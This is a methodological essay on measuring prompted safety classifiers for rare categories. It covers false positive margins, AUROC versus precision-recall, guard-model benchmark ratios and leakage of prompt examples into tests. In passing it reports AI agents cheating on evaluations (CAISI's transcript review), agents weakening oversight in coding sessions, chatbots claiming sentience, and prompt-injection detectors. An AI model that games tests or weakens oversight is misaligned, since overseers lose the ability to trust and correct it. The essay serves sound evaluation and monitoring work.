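Even 10 flags don't give a precise estimate. Brabec and colleagues use the example of a 0.1% false positive rate on 10,000 negatives, where a few more or fewer flags would change the result considerably. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%, so precision in traffic could be from 33% to 62%.

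They also prove a bound on the combined uncertainty. If the margins of error for recall and the false positive rate are each expressed as a share of the measured value, the range of possible precision is never wider than the larger share, whatever the prevalence. For a recall of 0.60 ± 0.06 and a false positive rate of 0.1% ± 0.01%, both margins are 10%, so the range is at most 10 percentage points wide. If the margin for the false positive rate grows to 0.05%, it still looks small but is half the rate, so the bound rises to 50 points, though the widest possible range is about 31 points.

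For the self-harm category, 160 to 400 negatives would be enough to compare classifiers by AUROC. A claim about a false positive rate of 0.1% would require at least 3,000 negatives, and preferably 10,000 or more, with very few hidden positives among them. If that is too much labelling, the builder can still report that the rate is below 0.75%.

### The dispute over AUROC and precision-recall curves

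Many researchers recommend the precision-recall curve, or the area under it, when positives are rare, because they worry that AUROC can make a classifier look good even if most of its flags are wrong. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues for this view in detail.

They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives and either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives. At one threshold, a classifier caught 500 positives and wrongly flagged 16% of negatives, which gave 160 false positives in the balanced set and 1,600 in the larger set. Precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, but the ROC curve stayed the same. Two of their classifiers had the same AUROC of 0.8, but their precision-recall curves differed because one placed many more positives at the top of its ranking.

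Saito and Rehmsmeier then retested five programs that search for the genes of microRNAs, small molecules that help regulate other genes. On a set with 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, while MiRFinder had 0.772. But MiRFinder had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, 0.106 compared with 0.054 for RNAmicro. A biologist who could check only the top candidates would have been better off with MiRFinder, which reached a precision of about 25% at 25% recall.

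Richardson and colleagues reply that rare positives don't inflate AUROC, because it doesn't depend on their prevalence. In their simulations, each of three classifiers of different quality kept the same typical AUROC at ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99, while the area under its precision-recall curve changed drastically. They accept that the full AUROC can hide differences at the top of the ranking, so they suggest calculating the area only up to a false positive rate of 10%. This partial area separated classifiers like Saito and Rehmsmeier's two and still didn't change with the ratio. In the running example, a limit of 10% is far too high, because precision in traffic would be below 1% there, but the same calculation works with a lower limit.

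*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows exactly where the two measures differ. AUROC is 1 minus the average false positive rate when the threshold is set at the score of a random positive. For AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, each false positive rate is first divided by the share of all examples above the threshold, and the average is multiplied by the share of negatives in the test before being subtracted from 1. Few examples lie above a high threshold, so AUPRC penalises mistakes near the top of the ranking much more heavily than mistakes lower down.

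Suppose a classifier ranks ten examples, and the two positives come 2nd and 10th. AUROC is 7/16, or 0.44, and average precision is (1/2 + 2/10)/2 = 0.35. Moving the 2nd-place positive to 1st raises AUROC to 0.50 and average precision to 0.60. Moving the 10th-place positive to 9th instead also raises AUROC to 0.50, but it raises average precision only to 0.36.

So the choice between AUROC and AUPRC depends on which mistakes matter to the user. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC for general comparisons, when nobody yet knows how harmful each kind of error will be, and for uses where missed positives are especially harmful. They recommend AUPRC where false positives are costly and people will act only on the top-ranked examples, as in choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

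The researchers also warn that choosing by AUPRC can favor groups with higher prevalence. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive, and they repeatedly picked the best of 15 random changes to the ranking. Picking by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while picking by AUPRC improved it for the 5% group and worsened it for the 1% group. The effect was mild on four real datasets, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence. A developer who chooses between prompts by average precision could likewise worsen the ranking for users of a language in which the category is rarer.

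The general claim that AUPRC is better for rare positives has spread with little support. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) also rejects the common argument that AUPRC's lower values show that AUROC overestimates performance, since the two metrics measure different things.

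The concern behind the claim persists. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) examines three problems, including credit card fraud, in which positives make up 0.17% to 2.9% of examples. It concludes that AUROC can hide important differences when one kind of error does more harm than the other. This is compatible with McDermott and colleagues' result, because unequal harm makes one part of the ranking matter more than another.

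Average precision has another disadvantage for a per-category benchmark, because the weight it gives to false positives depends on how many negatives the builder happened to include. A balanced test gives them very little weight. AUROC doesn't solve the problem. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), which describes a competition to detect early cancer of the oesophagus, points out that neither metric alone reflects the workload that false alarms create.

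### Recall at a fixed low false positive rate

A more direct solution is to report recall at false positive rates that would be tolerable in use. *PSA*, an online post for AI alignment researchers, recommends reporting recall at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% whenever they present a classifier for misalignment. It also recommends plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes, which makes the region below a 1% false positive rate easier to see.

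The post borrows this practice from research on privacy attacks. Suppose one attack confidently extracts a secret about 1 person in 1,000 and guesses at random for everyone else, while another does slightly better than chance for everyone. Both can have the same AUROC, almost exactly 0.5, but only the first is a serious threat. The post argues that AI alignment is similar to privacy research because rare events matter a lot in both.

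Brabec and Machlica make a similar argument about network intrusion detection, where they consider only false positive rates up to 0.01% usable. This makes 99.99% of the area that AUROC measures irrelevant. As a rule of thumb, if the false positive rate equals the prevalence, about half of all flags are wrong even when the classifier catches every positive. For the self-harm category, the relevant false positive rates are therefore about 0.1% and below.

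The number of negatives in the test set limits which of these figures a builder can report. With 40 negatives, the false positive rate moves in steps of 2.5 percentage points, so "recall at 1%" means recall with no false positives, which depends entirely on the score of the highest-ranked negative. With 400 negatives, a 1% rate allows four false positives, but a 0.1% rate still allows none. Recall at 0.1% needs at least 1,000 negatives to be defined and about 10,000 to be reasonably stable. A classifier that returns only yes or no has a single recall and a single false positive rate, so the builder can report only that pair.

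### The class balance behind guard-model comparisons

Guard models are classifiers that screen an AI product's prompts or replies. Recent comparisons of these models still often lead with F1 or recall on test sets whose ratio of negatives to positives is far from that of ordinary traffic.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with NVIDIA, uses the average F1 on three datasets as its headline score, with equal weights so that the largest, ToxicChat, doesn't dominate the average. But about 7% of the prompts in ToxicChat are toxic, while 44% of those in XSTest (200 of 450) are unsafe. A model with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. If its false positive rate doubled to 10%, its F1 would fall by about 0.14 on ToxicChat and 0.03 on XSTest. The same increase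 in false positive rate would therefore lower the headline score about five times as much on ToxicChat as on XSTest, even though the datasets have equal weight.

Artificial Analysis also plots recall against the share of safe prompts that each model lets through, and warns that F1 doesn't show where the errors come from. Readers choosing a model for a particular product should start with that plot.

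Harsh and colleagues rank 14 open models by recall, because they consider missed harmful content a greater risk than false alarms. In their collection, 54.7% of the 79,331 texts are unsafe. A program that flagged everything would rank first, with 100% recall, and its F1 of 0.71 would be higher than that of eight of the 14 models.

Alibaba's Qwen Guard comes first with 84% recall, but its recall and precision imply that it also flags 46% of the safe texts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is 13th, with 25% recall and a false positive rate of about 7%. If unsafe texts were rarer than about 1 in 12, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b would have a higher F1 than Qwen Guard. PoliteGuard, a small model that detects impolite language, also has a much higher F1 than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (0.58 against 0.38). But PoliteGuard flags 59% of the unsafe texts and 54% of the safe ones, so it hardly distinguishes between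 them.

The false positive rates may be too high for all the models, because the safe texts come from a single source and their labels depend on whether an automated toxicity score is above 0.5. Harsh and colleagues tried other cutoffs, and Qwen Guard had the highest recall at every one. But its F1 rank fell from first of 14 models at a cutoff of 0.3, where 90.6% of the texts are unsafe, to tenth at 0.7, where 24.4% are. ShieldGemma, a more cautious model from Google, rose from 11th to third. These changes in rank are partly due to the changed labels rather than the ratio.

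Much of the difference between Qwen Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b comes from their thresholds for calling a text unsafe. Qwen Guard labels each text "safe", "controversial" or "unsafe", and Harsh and colleagues counted "controversial" as unsafe. When they counted it as safe instead, recall fell to 47% and precision rose to 89%, which would have put the model tenth by recall. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 7%, almost the same as that of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. At that rate, Qwen Guard catches 47% of the unsafe texts, compared with 25% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

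## How examples used to write the prompt end up in the test

The calculations so far are for a self-harm classifier that the developer finished before anyone tested it. In practice, developers write prompts while looking at examples, and a rare category has so few examples that the same ones often end up in the test. The score then includes successes on cases that developers had already adjusted the classifier to handle.

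### How a developer makes a prompted classifier

Writing the prompt usually starts with a draft definition, such as "flag any reply that encourages the user to hurt themselves". The developer adds a few example cases, runs the classifier on some labelled conversations, reads its mistakes and revises the prompt. Along the way, the developer picks a language model and, if it outputs scores, a threshold. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, describes this as a cycle of four phases: define, test, diagnose and fix.

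Commey recommends keeping a "golden set" of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to rerun after every change. Rerunning it is a good way to notice when a new rule breaks something that used to work. But every rerun can also influence the next revision. Commey warns that a prompt repeatedly optimised against a fixed test set may improve on those examples without improving on new ones. One symptom is that the prompt fails on paraphrased versions of the test cases.

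The finished prompt can contain a lot of material from examples. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how a US government centre for AI evaluation looks for AI agents that cheat on its tests. The prompt includes a rubric of known ways to cheat on the benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude under each. It also includes the transcript and information about the task, such as the intended solution. Three language models each give a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported the cases with an average of at least 5. Someone has to read transcripts to list the known ways to cheat, write the examples, and perhaps choose the cutoff.

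An example belongs to the design set if the classifier might have turned out differently without it. Many such examples never appear in the prompt.

### Six channels of overlap

The overlap is easiest to see when the prompt quotes a conversation that is also in the test. If the prompt labels that conversation as encouragement of self-harm, the model can classify it correctly just by matching it to the quoted copy. This can happen when researchers feed labelled examples back into the prompt between rounds, as in Wiedemann and Wehrend's antisemitism study.

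A rule can carry the same information as a quoted example. Suppose the classifier misses a reply that calls self-harm "a way to cope", and the developer adds a rule that such descriptions count as encouragement. The classifier now catches that reply. Some of the improvement is real if the rule also helps with other replies, but if it fits only this one, the test score rises without the classifier doing better on anything else. Deleting quoted examples from the test leaves this reply in, because the prompt doesn't quote it.

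Setting the threshold on the test examples can also make results look better than they would on new examples. Suppose the developer sets it at the 36th-highest of the 40 positives' scores, so that recall is exactly 90%. The 40 scores leave 41 gaps where a new score could fall, including those above the highest and below the lowest. A new positive from the same population is equally likely to fall in any of them, and 36 are above the threshold. Expected recall on new positives is therefore 36/41, or 87.8%. With 400 positives and the threshold at the 360th-highest score, it would be 360/401, or 89.8%. A threshold just above the highest score among 400 negatives gives a measured false positive rate of zero, but the expected rate on new negatives is 1/401, or about 0.25%.

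A developer can also leak information by using test scores to choose between finished prompts or models. Someone who writes ten prompts without looking at the test set, then keeps the one that scores best on it, has used every test example to make that choice.

Near-copies are harder to spot. The builder may remove a quoted message from the test but keep the next message from the same conversation, or another conversation by the same user. In the 2026 study of 8,600 coding sessions, one user's sessions accounted for almost half of the severe cases in which an agent weakened oversight. If a prompt quoted one of these sessions, a test on the others would partly measure how well the classifier handles that user's projects.

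Finally, people sometimes revise the labels to agree with the model. Suppose the self-harm collection originally had 44 positives, of which the classifier caught 36, or 82%. The developer rereads the 8 misses and decides that 4 don't belong to the category. Recall is now 36/40, or 90%. Each of the 4 decisions may be reasonable, but nobody reread the 36 caught positives with the same scepticism, and some of those might not belong either.

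### What 12 reused positives do to recall

Suppose the self-harm prompt quotes 12 of the 40 positives in the test set and the classifier catches all 12. It also catches 24 of the other 28. Reported recall is 36/40, or 90%, but recall on the positives not quoted in the prompt is 24/28, or 86%.

In general, let w be the share of test positives that come from the design set, t_d the recall on these, and t_n the recall on new positives. Reported recall is too high by

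w(t_d − t_n).

In the example this is 0.3 × (1 − 0.857) = 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points. The difference looks larger in miss rates, which are 14% on unseen positives and 10% on the benchmark.

The builder couldn't detect this bias from the test alone. The Wilson interval for 24 out of 28 is 69% to 94%, which includes 90%. But reusing positives nearly always raises recall, whereas random error is equally likely to raise or lower it.

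The 86% may still be wrong for real traffic. Developers often quote clear cases. If the classifier would have caught all 12 without seeing them, quoting them didn't inflate the score on the original 40, and the remaining 28 are harder than average, so 86% is too low. If the developer quoted cases that an earlier version of the prompt had missed, the 28 are easier than average and 86% is too high. The 28 are as representative as the original 40 only if the developer picked the 12 at random.

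### Why rare categories suffer most

A prompt needs roughly as many examples for a rare category as for a common one, so the examples make up a much larger share of the rare category's positives. The next table changes only the size of the category, keeping the 12 quoted positives and the 86% recall on unseen ones.

| Known positives | Share quoted in the prompt | Reported recall | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
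| 40 | 30% | 90.0% | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 12% | 87.4% | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 85.9% | 0.2 points |

A macro average passes the smallest category's inflation on at full weight.

The builder of a small category also has more reason to reuse prompt examples in the test. Leaving 12 of 1,000 positives out of the test barely changes the confidence interval, but leaving out 12 of 40 widens an interval that was already wide. Rare positives are more likely to come from a few people or conversations, so it is harder to keep near-copies of the prompt examples out of the test.

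Reusing prompt examples in the test usually distorts the false positive rate much less than recall, because the builder can draw fresh negatives from a large pool. Even reusing as many negatives as positives has little effect. Suppose 12 of the 400 test negatives appear in the prompt as examples of what not to flag. The classifier flags none of these and 20 of the other 388. The reported false positive rate is 5.0%, and the rate on unseen negatives is 5.2%. This difference is less than 0.2 points, compared with the more than 4 points by which reusing 12 positives moved recall.

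Precision therefore hardly changes either. At a ratio of 1:10, lowering recall from 90% to 86% reduces it only from 64% to 63%.

Hard negatives are an exception, since they can be as scarce as positives. If the builder has only 20 supportive conversations about self-harm, the prompt may well quote 5 of them. If the classifier flags none of those 5 and 6 of the other 15, the measured false positive rate on supportive conversations is 30%, but the rate on the 15 that aren't in the prompt is 40%.

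### How much the wording can matter

Developers have good reason to try many versions of a prompt. Fomin tested four prompts on one small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, using 10,054 texts. Some of the texts contained indirect injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an AI model reads, such as an email. The last three columns of this table use the F1 formula from the discussion of sampling ratios.

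| Prompt | Recall | False positive rate | F1 at 1:1 | F1 at 1:10 | F1 at 1:100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question without examples | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

The ranking by F1 depends on the ratio of negatives to positives, as it did for the two self-harm classifiers compared earlier, and a different prompt comes first in each column. On a balanced test, the security analyst prompt ranks first by a wide margin, although it flagged 91% of the benign emails in one dataset and Fomin considers it unusable in practice.

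Fomin tried a fifth prompt, which asked the model to reason step by step, but left it out of the comparison. On adversarial texts, the model's output always broke off before it reached a verdict.

The effect of changing a prompt can be hard to predict. Commey tested five prompt variants with two models on tasks other than detection, with 30 cases per task. Stricter instructions about the output format helped both models extract structured data. But when Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, the number of document-based answering tests that Qwen 2.5 passed fell from 26 of 30 to 9. A developer who can't tell in advance which wording will help has to try several and compare the results.

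### Keeping the best of ten

Fomin's differences are far too large to be due to chance, and choosing a prompt based on such differences brings a real improvement. Problems arise when several prompts are about equally good and the test has few positives.

Suppose a developer writes ten prompts for the self-harm category, each with a true recall of 90%, and tests them all on the same 40 positives. Each prompt catches 36 on average, but by luck some catch 38 or 39 and others 33 or 34. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the ten would catch 38.6 on average, for a recall of about 97%. A developer who chose that prompt and reported its score would overstate its recall by almost 7 points, even though none of the prompts contains a test example.

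This bias depends on the standard deviation of measured recall, which is √(t(1 − t)/n), where t is the true recall and n is the number of positives. With 40 positives, the standard deviation is 4.7 points. The best of ten independent, normally distributed results is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the bias is roughly 7.3 points (slightly less in practice, because recall can't exceed 100%). With 400 positives, the bias would be about 2.3 points.

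The errors of real prompts aren't independent, because different versions of a prompt usually run on the same model and fail on many of the same examples. Suppose all ten prompts catch the same 34 positives, miss the same 2, and have an even chance of catching each of the remaining 4. Average recall is still 90%, but the best prompt catches about 37.5 positives on average, so the bias falls to 3.6 points. If all ten prompts made the same errors, there would be no bias, because they would all have the same recall.

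Luck can also lower the measured false positive rate, but the effect is smaller with a large pool of negatives. If all ten prompts had a true false positive rate of 5% with independent errors, the developer might instead pick the one with the lowest measured rate. That rate would be about 1.7 percentage points too low with 400 negatives and 0.5 points too low with 4,000.

### Twenty-eight behaviours in the chat logs of 19 people

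Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, built a prompted classifier for 28 behaviours, some by the user, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others by the chatbot, such as claiming to be sentient. They applied it to 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people. An overlapping team built DelusionEval from the same messages.

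Five team members began by reading three complete logs, the only ones they had at the time, and listing recurring themes. The team later narrowed 53 candidate behaviours to 28, weighing how harmful and how common each one was. To refine the prompts, they labelled a sample of messages by hand, had a language model label the same messages, and revised the codebook, which contains the definitions and examples, to address the disagreements. They did this three times.

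Each behaviour ended up with a description and up to 12 positive and negative examples, with reasons. One negative example for suicidal thoughts is song lyrics about the singer's own death. The classifier, Gemini 3 Flash, read each message and the three before it, then gave a score from 0 to 10. A message counted as positive at 7 or above for 16 behaviours and at 9 or above for the other 12, which included all eight about suicide, self-harm and violence.

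For the validation, Moore and colleagues drew 20 messages per behaviour, or 560 in total. For each behaviour, they drew ten messages that the model had flagged and ten at random. Three members of the research team who already knew the codebook labelled each message without seeing the model's answer, and the majority label counted as correct.

| Messages | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Kappa |
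|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280 drawn as flagged | 164/166 (99%) | 86/114 (75%) | 66% | 0.264 |
| 280 random | 19/25 (76%) | 30/255 (12%) | 39% | 0.448 |
| All 560 | 183/191 (96%) | 116/369 (31%) | 61% | 0.566 |

The headline kappa between the model and the human majority is 0.566, higher than the kappa in either half of the sample. The flagged half is mostly positive and the random half mostly negative, so the pooled kappa also measures how well the model tells the two halves apart.

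The 96% recall is also mostly a product of the sampling, because the classifier had already flagged half the messages. Recall on the random half is 76%, with an interval of 57% to 89%. Even this mainly reflects the common behaviours, since ten random messages will rarely include a rare one. For suicidal thoughts, the classifier caught all 8 positives, but they almost certainly all came from the ten messages it had already flagged.

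Moore and colleagues don't say whether they excluded from the test messages that they had used as examples or in the three rounds of refinement. For common behaviours this hardly matters. The classifier found positive affirmation in 134,628 messages, so if six of those were examples in the prompt, the chance of drawing any of them in a sample of ten would be about 1 in 2,200. But it flagged only 81 messages for suicidal thoughts. If six of those were examples, a sample of ten would include at least one 56% of the time.

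Since the sampling already fixes recall for the rare behaviours, this kind of overlap would mainly raise precision. For suicidal thoughts, the effect would be small. Two team members read all 81 flagged messages and confirmed 69, a precision of 85%. If six of the confirmed messages were quoted examples, precision on the others would be 63/75, or 84%. They also read all 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed 82, or 62%. For both behaviours, they analysed only the confirmed messages.

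The choice of cutoffs could matter more. At the cutoffs that Moore and colleagues report, 30 of the 280 messages drawn as flagged are no longer flagged, which suggests that the team drew them at lower cutoffs and later raised some of these. Human labelers marked 28 of the 30 as negative, so without the change, precision in the flagged half would have been 59% (166/280) instead of 66%. One table caption mentions "the cutoffs from the validation set", but the paper doesn't explain how the team chose them. The improvement is real if they used other messages, but if they used these 560, some of it comes from fitting the cutoffs to the test set.

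The test set is likely to contain near-copies of the design messages, because both come from the same 19 people. One person supplied 31% of all messages, and only three people had five or more messages expressing suicidal thoughts. Another person pasted a ritual text into many conversations, revising it along the way. The classifier also reads the three preceding messages, so a test message's context can include one the team used to refine the prompt.

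This is less of a problem for Moore and colleagues than it would be for the developer of a general detector. They wanted to describe these logs, and they explicitly don't offer the classifier as a way to identify delusional conversations elsewhere. To describe the logs, the classifier only has to work on other messages by the same people. A company that adopted it to monitor its own users would need to test it on messages from different people.

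### Keeping the worked examples separate

The 2026 study of coding sessions, by contrast, took the worked examples in its rubrics from a held-out set of runs that its researchers had spot-checked. To produce each rubric, the researchers gave Claude Fable an intuitive description of the behaviour, finished rubrics for unrelated behaviours, and annotated transcripts that contained the behaviour. Claude Fable turned these into a detailed rubric, which the researchers reviewed and rewrote where necessary.

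This deals with quotation, but the researchers still wrote rules in response to errors. They applied each rubric to 100 random runs, read the cases it flagged as severe, and revised it. They also compared its verdicts with a small set of hand-labelled transcripts. After several rounds, they had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it, then reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubric again.

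The 100 runs would have had little direct effect on the results even if the final count included them. They equal about 1.2% of the 8,600 sessions, and at a rate of around 2% they would contain about two severe cases of each behaviour. The way the researchers looked for errors probably matters more. They particularly wanted to avoid false positives among the severe cases, so they mostly reread sessions the judge had flagged. This shows where a rubric is too broad, but it reveals few of the cases the rubric misses. Only the small hand-labelled set could reveal those. Each revision could have made the judge miss more severe cases without anyone noticing, in which case the true rates are higher than the reported 1.8% and 1.9%.

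## How large the inflation from reused examples is

In the running example, reusing 12 of the 40 positives raises reported recall by about 4 points. That figure assumes an invented gap, in which the classifier caught all 12 reused positives but only 86% of the other 28. Researchers have measured real gaps after three practices: training a model on test items, choosing prompts or settings by their scores on test items, and testing many versions on one fixed set. The effects range from almost nothing to more than 20 points, so a result for one practice is a poor guide to the others.

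### Training on test items

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences for data leakage, which includes training a model on possible test data. It found leakage throughout 15 papers and in parts of another 5, and judged it likely in 27 more. These make up 65% of the papers, although another passage gives 57%. In a typical "likely" case, the test data were public before the model's training ended, but nobody outside the company that built the model knows whether it trained on them. The count therefore measures how common the risk of leakage is, not how many results are wrong.

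They also measured the effect of leakage directly, using three collections of program code, Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul, in which each function is labeled for whether it contains a security flaw. They split each collection into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and fine-tuned CodeT5+, a language model for code. They then fine-tuned five more models per collection, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set to the training data. F1 rose almost linearly with the leaked share, and leaking 20% of the test set raised it by 0.08 to 0.11.

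We would expect a straight line if the models memorised the leaked functions and did no better on the rest. F1 isn't an average over items, but treating it as one gives a rough estimate of the effect. The score on the leaked fifth would have had to rise by about 0.4 to 0.55 to raise the total by 0.08 to 0.11.

Such a large rise is possible only if the model starts with many errors. The self-harm classifier already catches 90% of positives, so perfect recall on a random fifth of them would add only 2 points. The large rise also came from fine-tuning, which adjusted the model's weights towards the right labels over ten passes through the training data. Quoting a few conversations in a prompt doesn't change the weights, and helps on those conversations only if the model uses the quoted copies. However, a prompt for a rare category can easily reuse more than a fifth of the positives.

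A model may also have seen a public benchmark before anyone turns it into a classifier. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved questions and one test question from a benchmark, then let it keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 80% of the questions and their answers in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. When the researchers marked every recited item as wrong, the models' average scores over 20 benchmarks fell by 1.3 to 16.6 points.

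Counting recited questions as wrong overstates the inflation, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. Doing so cut ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, but the same figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered 92% of the recited questions and 86% of the others. If the others are a fair comparison, memorisation added about 5 points, not 74. It may have added more, since the model could have trained on questions it didn't recite.

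Contamination also varies between benchmarks. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first halves of 100 functions from PrimeVul, and no model completed any of them correctly. A model can benefit from having seen a function without being able to reproduce it, so this is only moderate evidence that PrimeVul is uncontaminated. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) consider it almost certain that the popular public datasets for prompt-injection detection are in the training data of modern models.

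### Near-copies in training and test data

Goehausen and Sousa evaluate their detector, Gate, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. Like Fomin, they use five-fold cross-validation. Their headline results come from a split by row, which treats every prompt as separate, so one of two nearly identical prompts can be in the training set and the other in the test set. For comparison, they also split by group, keeping each group entirely in training or entirely in testing. They put two prompts in the same group if both come from the same longer text, or if their sets of five-character sequences overlap by about 80% or more.

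The difference in F1 between the two splits should estimate the inflation from near-copies. But the paper doesn't report this difference, so readers can't tell how much near-copies raise the headline F1 of 97.4%. The method would also miss thorough paraphrases and translations, because they share few character sequences with the original.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports scores for two splits. A trained classifier was 100% accurate on a random tenth of the data, where 70% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Accuracy was 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types missing from the training data. The 24.5-point difference can't all be inflation from near-copies, because the second test also used unfamiliar kinds of attack. Fomin's experiment with held-out datasets has the same ambiguity.

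*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026), a paper from outside safety research, offers a cleaner comparison. It tests models that sort purchase records into categories. Keeping records with identical text on the same side of the train-test split lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points for trained models that rely on the words in each record. The accuracy of DistilBERT, a small language model, fell from 43.8% to 40.4% on one dataset and from 87.1% to 83.0% on another.

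The first dataset also shows that deleting repeated items from a finished test can overcorrect. When the data was split by row, DistilBERT was right on 54.0% of the records whose text had appeared in training and on 29.6% of the rest. Deleting the repeats would give a score of 29.6%, well below the 40.4% from the grouped split, probably because records with no duplicate in the training data are unusual and therefore harder than average. Deleting the 12 quoted positives from the self-harm test could also make its score too low if they were the clearest cases.

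### Choosing prompts by their scores

Researchers worried about selecting on test data long before prompted classifiers existed. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) argued that low variance matters at least as much as unbiasedness in a score used to choose between models. If the score is noisy, the developer can overfit by choosing a model that scored well partly by chance, as in the earlier example of keeping the best of ten prompts.

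*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) applied this concern to prompts. Many papers had reported that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, but researchers often chose the prompts using many more. Perez and colleagues tested nine models on 41 sets of factual questions, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts per set. They tried to choose a prompt using only five examples.

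The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones, which were identified using held-out questions. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. The 5 to 7 point gap measures how much additional examples help in choosing a prompt, not how much reuse inflates a score. If the best prompt was picked and scored on the same held-out questions, part of the gap would be due to luck.

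Newer studies measure the inflation more directly by having a language model rewrite the prompt, which lets researchers control exactly which examples influence the result. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 revise prompts for two smaller models on five benchmarks. They usually kept the version that scored best on a small validation set, then tested it on new items. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for an AI agent that searches documents and writes reports with citations. They repeated the whole process three times and tested each winning prompt on 500 tasks about new topics.

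| Task | Validation items | Gain on validation items (points) | Gain on new items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying hearsay evidence, GPT-4.1 Mini | 25 | +20.0 | +2.0 |
| Identifying hearsay evidence, GPT-4o-mini | 25 | +12.0 | −2.0 |
| Removing private details from requests, GPT-4.1 Mini | 30 | +23.3 | +26.3 |
| Obeying exact instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 14 | +14.3 | +23.8 |
| Writing research reports, first run | 24 | +20.2 | +7.9 |
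| Writing research reports, second run | 24 | +29.0 | +13.0 |
| Writing research reports, third run | 24 | +14.7 | +11.2 |

In the 17 runs where Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser changed the prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 on new ones. The gains varied a lot between runs, partly because most of the test sets had only 30 to 66 items. The hearsay task is the closest to detection, since the model applies a written definition and answers yes or no. On that task, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 19 to 24 correct answers out of 25 on the validation set, but only from 35 to 36 out of 49 on the test set.

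Copying doesn't explain these gaps. Mitra and Mahmud told the optimiser not to reuse the scenarios it had seen, and searched the finished prompts for eight-word sequences from the benchmark items. They found none in 16 of 19 prompts, and only a stock mathematical phrase or an answer template in the other three. Removing quoted examples from a test would therefore not have removed this inflation.

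In a separate experiment, Mitra and Mahmud used an earlier version of their method to rewrite the hearsay prompt twice, once with the 64 test items withheld and once with those items supplied to the optimiser as feedback. The first prompt got 47 of the 64 right (73%), and the second got 61 (95%). The 22-point difference is too large to be sampling error on 64 items, although they ran the experiment only once. If the gap were the same for a self-harm prompt and 30% of the positives had shaped it, reported recall would be about 6.6 points too high. However, a classifier with 90% recall on new positives can gain at most 10 points on reused ones, so with the same 30% overlap its reported recall could be at most 3 points too high.

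Lumer and colleagues looked at copying more closely because nearly half of the winning prompt from their optimiser's first run consisted of training questions paired with answers. The prompt gained 9.0 points on those 24 training questions, only slightly more than the 7.9 it gained on new topics. They attribute the much larger validation gain to picking the best of several prompts on a small set with noisy scoring.

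The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. Based on the spread of results on the 500 new tasks, the average change over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If six equally good rewrites had independent errors, the best-scoring one would appear about 8 points better than it is. The actual gap averaged 10.6 points over the three runs.

It would be risky to infer from the research agent's results that quoting test examples in a detection prompt is harmless. The agent already answered about 92% of the training questions correctly, and most of its score depended on whether its sources supported its claims, which a copied answer did little to improve. A detection test scores only the label, so quoting a labelled test conversation in the prompt gives the classifier the full answer.

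In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that an automatic optimiser developed on 30 examples scored 34.0%, while the original prompt scored 62.4%. The paper attributes this to overfitting, though a rewritten prompt can also fail for simpler reasons, such as a confusing output format. By contrast, *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) found that agreement between different prompts differed only slightly between the 150 hospital notes used to refine the prompts and 150 held-out notes. This isn't direct evidence about inflated accuracy.

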